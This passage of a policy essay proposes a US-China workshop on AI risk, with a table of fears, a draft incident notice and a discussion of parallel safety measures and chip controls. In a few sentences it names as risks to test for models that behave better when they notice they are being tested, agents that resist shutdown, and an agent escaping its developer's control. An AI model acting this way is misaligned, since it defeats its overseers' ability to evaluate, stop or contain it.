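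The fear of losing control of AI needs similar care. The group first writes "models pass their safety tests" as evidence against it, then remembers that some models behave better when they notice they are being tested. It settles on outside testers repeatedly trying and failing to make an agent resist shutdown, which is better evidence but still not proof.

### The finished table

| Fear | Who holds it | Interest behind it | What would lessen it | What would confirm it | Outcome |
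|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Americans | Learning quickly that China has broken a limit | China's declared data centres match outside estimates of its chips and electricity use | A large undeclared data centre | Study ways to check computing power |
| Falling behind | Americans | Denying China's army an advantage | The American lead grows | Chinese models overtake American ones | Conflict remains |
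| Containment and technology denial | Chinese | Computing power that Washington cannot cut off | Licences for current chips for civilian companies that accept monitoring | A ban on chipmaking equipment that American allies also enforce | Conflict remains |
| Loss of control | Both | Being able to stop any AI system | Outside testers repeatedly fail to make agents resist shutdown | An agent escapes and its developer cannot stop it | Exchange testing methods |
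| An accident mistaken for an attack | Both | Time to learn what happened before retaliating | A practice call quickly reaches someone who understands AI | A call during a real incident goes unanswered | Give notice of serious AI incidents |

### A fear that leads to a modest step

The last row leads to the incident channel that the two governments have agreed to set up. The workshop could help define what counts as a serious incident and what a notice should contain.

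In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose defining an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This would exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. They also want the communication channel to be voluntary, run by civilian agencies and used regularly between emergencies. The existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too slow for an agent spreading through a network.

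The group can test this definition on cases. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because it is debatable whether it required a large-scale response. Lawfare's example of an American drone that malfunctions and loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea fits better, but a civilian agency may not know where the drone is. The two militaries are already discussing accident prevention, so the group could suggest leaving such cases to them.

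It then drafts a notice:

> "An AI system developed in our country is acting outside its operators' control and may enter systems in yours. We did not order this. We are trying to stop it and will contact you again within two hours."

An attacker could send the same notice, so it would not prove the sender's innocence. But an attacker who sent it would be warning his target, which gives the receiving government some reason to believe the notice. That government can also start protecting its systems before it decides whether to believe the sender.

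### A conflict that understanding does not remove

In the table, a growing American lead lessens the American fear of falling behind, but it looks like successful containment to the Chinese. Licences for current chips would reassure the Chinese and alarm the Americans.

After two days, participants might understand each other and still disagree. An American might say, "I see why you think we want to keep you second. As long as your army could use these chips, I would still refuse to sell them." A Chinese participant might answer, "I see why our army worries you. We will still build our own chips so that you cannot stop us."

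Zhu Feng of Nanjing University has a similar view of the two governments. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, he calls the Shenzhen summit the friendliest of the year but says it will not change Washington's basic choice to compete with China.

The two sides may still be able to make progress on part of the dispute. The Americans want a way to monitor computing power before they accept a limit, and Chinese companies would need to accept monitoring to show that their work was civilian. Both would benefit from a method that reveals what a data centre is doing without exposing its secrets. This could reassure Americans who object only to military use, but it would not satisfy Moolenaar, who also wants to protect America's lead.

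### What to do with the table

Before leaving, the group agrees on a short summary without names. It should include the unresolved rows, or officials will have to rediscover the conflict. It should also state that the participants spoke only for themselves.

The American participants should take it to more than one department. Bessent leads the AI dialogue from the Treasury, while the Commerce Department issues the chip rules, and the two have been quarrelling. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that China does not know who it can talk to in Washington.

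Officials could use the table before they act. An American official considering a ban on chipmaking equipment would know that Chinese specialists had said in advance they would see it as proof of containment. He might go ahead anyway, but he could not expect the Chinese specialists to see the ban as routine. The participants could meet again after three months to see which of the listed events had happened and whether anyone had changed their mind.

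A hostile government could also use the table to learn which gestures would reassure its rival, and then make them insincerely. The group should therefore prefer gestures that are hard to fake. For example, making a whole country's declarations match its chip purchases and electricity use is much harder than declaring one data centre.

### Trading concessions or acting in parallel

Participants could use the table to look for a trade, such as Chinese inspections in return for American chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, wants a narrower exchange that leaves chip controls unchanged. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes his proposal for agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

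*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it believes its security requires this, regardless of what the other does. The two governments still talk, so that each can learn to build safer systems and find out what precautions the other is taking. Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

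Sheehan does not expect either side to take the other's word. If Chinese officials claim to be testing for a risk, Americans can learn from a detailed conversation whether those officials have thought seriously about it. He says this builds confidence that the other side understands the danger, but not confidence in its intentions.

He would share techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, such as one that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt that one. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience regulating AI, though he would not copy its controls on speech.

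MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and cite the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made his policy depend on the other's.

Chinese researchers already appear to have their own reasons to work on safety. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the lab's results similar to his company's.

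The parallel approach avoids both positions in the exercise because it doesn't require an agreement, so the Americans have no limit to verify and Beijing has no agreement to withhold. It also avoids trading chips for safety work, which would give Beijing a reason to delay that work until Washington provided the chips.

The weakness of Sheehan's approach is that some precautions put whoever takes them alone at a disadvantage. A laboratory that tests whether its agents obey a shutdown command protects itself whatever its rivals do, but one that delays a model for six months may lose its lead. If each government would accept a delay only if the other did too, acting in parallel gives neither a reason to start, and they would again have to negotiate limits and verification. Sheehan admits that the approach may not be enough.

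Different rows can therefore suit different approaches. Testing methods and incident notices fit the parallel approach, though a notice is useful only if someone on the other side responds. A shared slowdown would require reciprocal commitments.

### Do chip controls belong in safety talks?

Many American supporters of a dialogue want to keep chip controls out of it because they fear one dispute will crowd out everything else. Sheehan thinks that safety measures adopted as a grudging concession would not work, and that Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep chip controls separate, recalling that the 2024 Geneva talks veered into political and trade complaints.

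The Geneva talks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because MacCarthy and Schonander themselves blame the mismatch between the two delegations. The talks might have gone better with engineers on both sides, even if someone had mentioned chips.

Leaving chips out also leaves the main Chinese fear unspoken. The column in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge is now to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding China back, rather than to convince China that the risks are serious. It is hard to see how an American could do that without discussing chip policy, the main reason for the officials' suspicion.

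MacCarthy and Schonander come close to this point when they write that Americans should not use safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, which they say is the purpose of export controls. A Chinese participant would want this assurance, but an American could hardly give it while refusing to discuss the controls.

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* suggests that Chinese leaders might feel freer to take precautions if such an assurance led them to believe that the United States did not intend to use AI to intrude on other countries' affairs. This is plausible, but words alone are unlikely to convince them so soon after a new chip rule.

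Before the Geneva talks, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, thought the two sides could not avoid their grievances entirely but should move on from them quickly, because a working group on AI would not resolve them.

The exercise separates explanation from bargaining. Chinese participants may explain what US export controls on chips lead them to expect, and the Americans must restate it accurately, but nobody may ask for or offer a change in the controls. The facilitators can also limit the time for each fear so that chips do not take up both days of the workshop. Official talks can then leave the controls to trade negotiators, who would at least have the workshop's summary.

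This rule is easier to follow in an unofficial workshop, where nobody has the power to lift a control. Chinese participants may still find it unfair, because the Americans would hear the Chinese side's main fear without having to act on it. The facilitators should apply the same rule to the American demand for verification, so that neither side has to make a concession to be heard.
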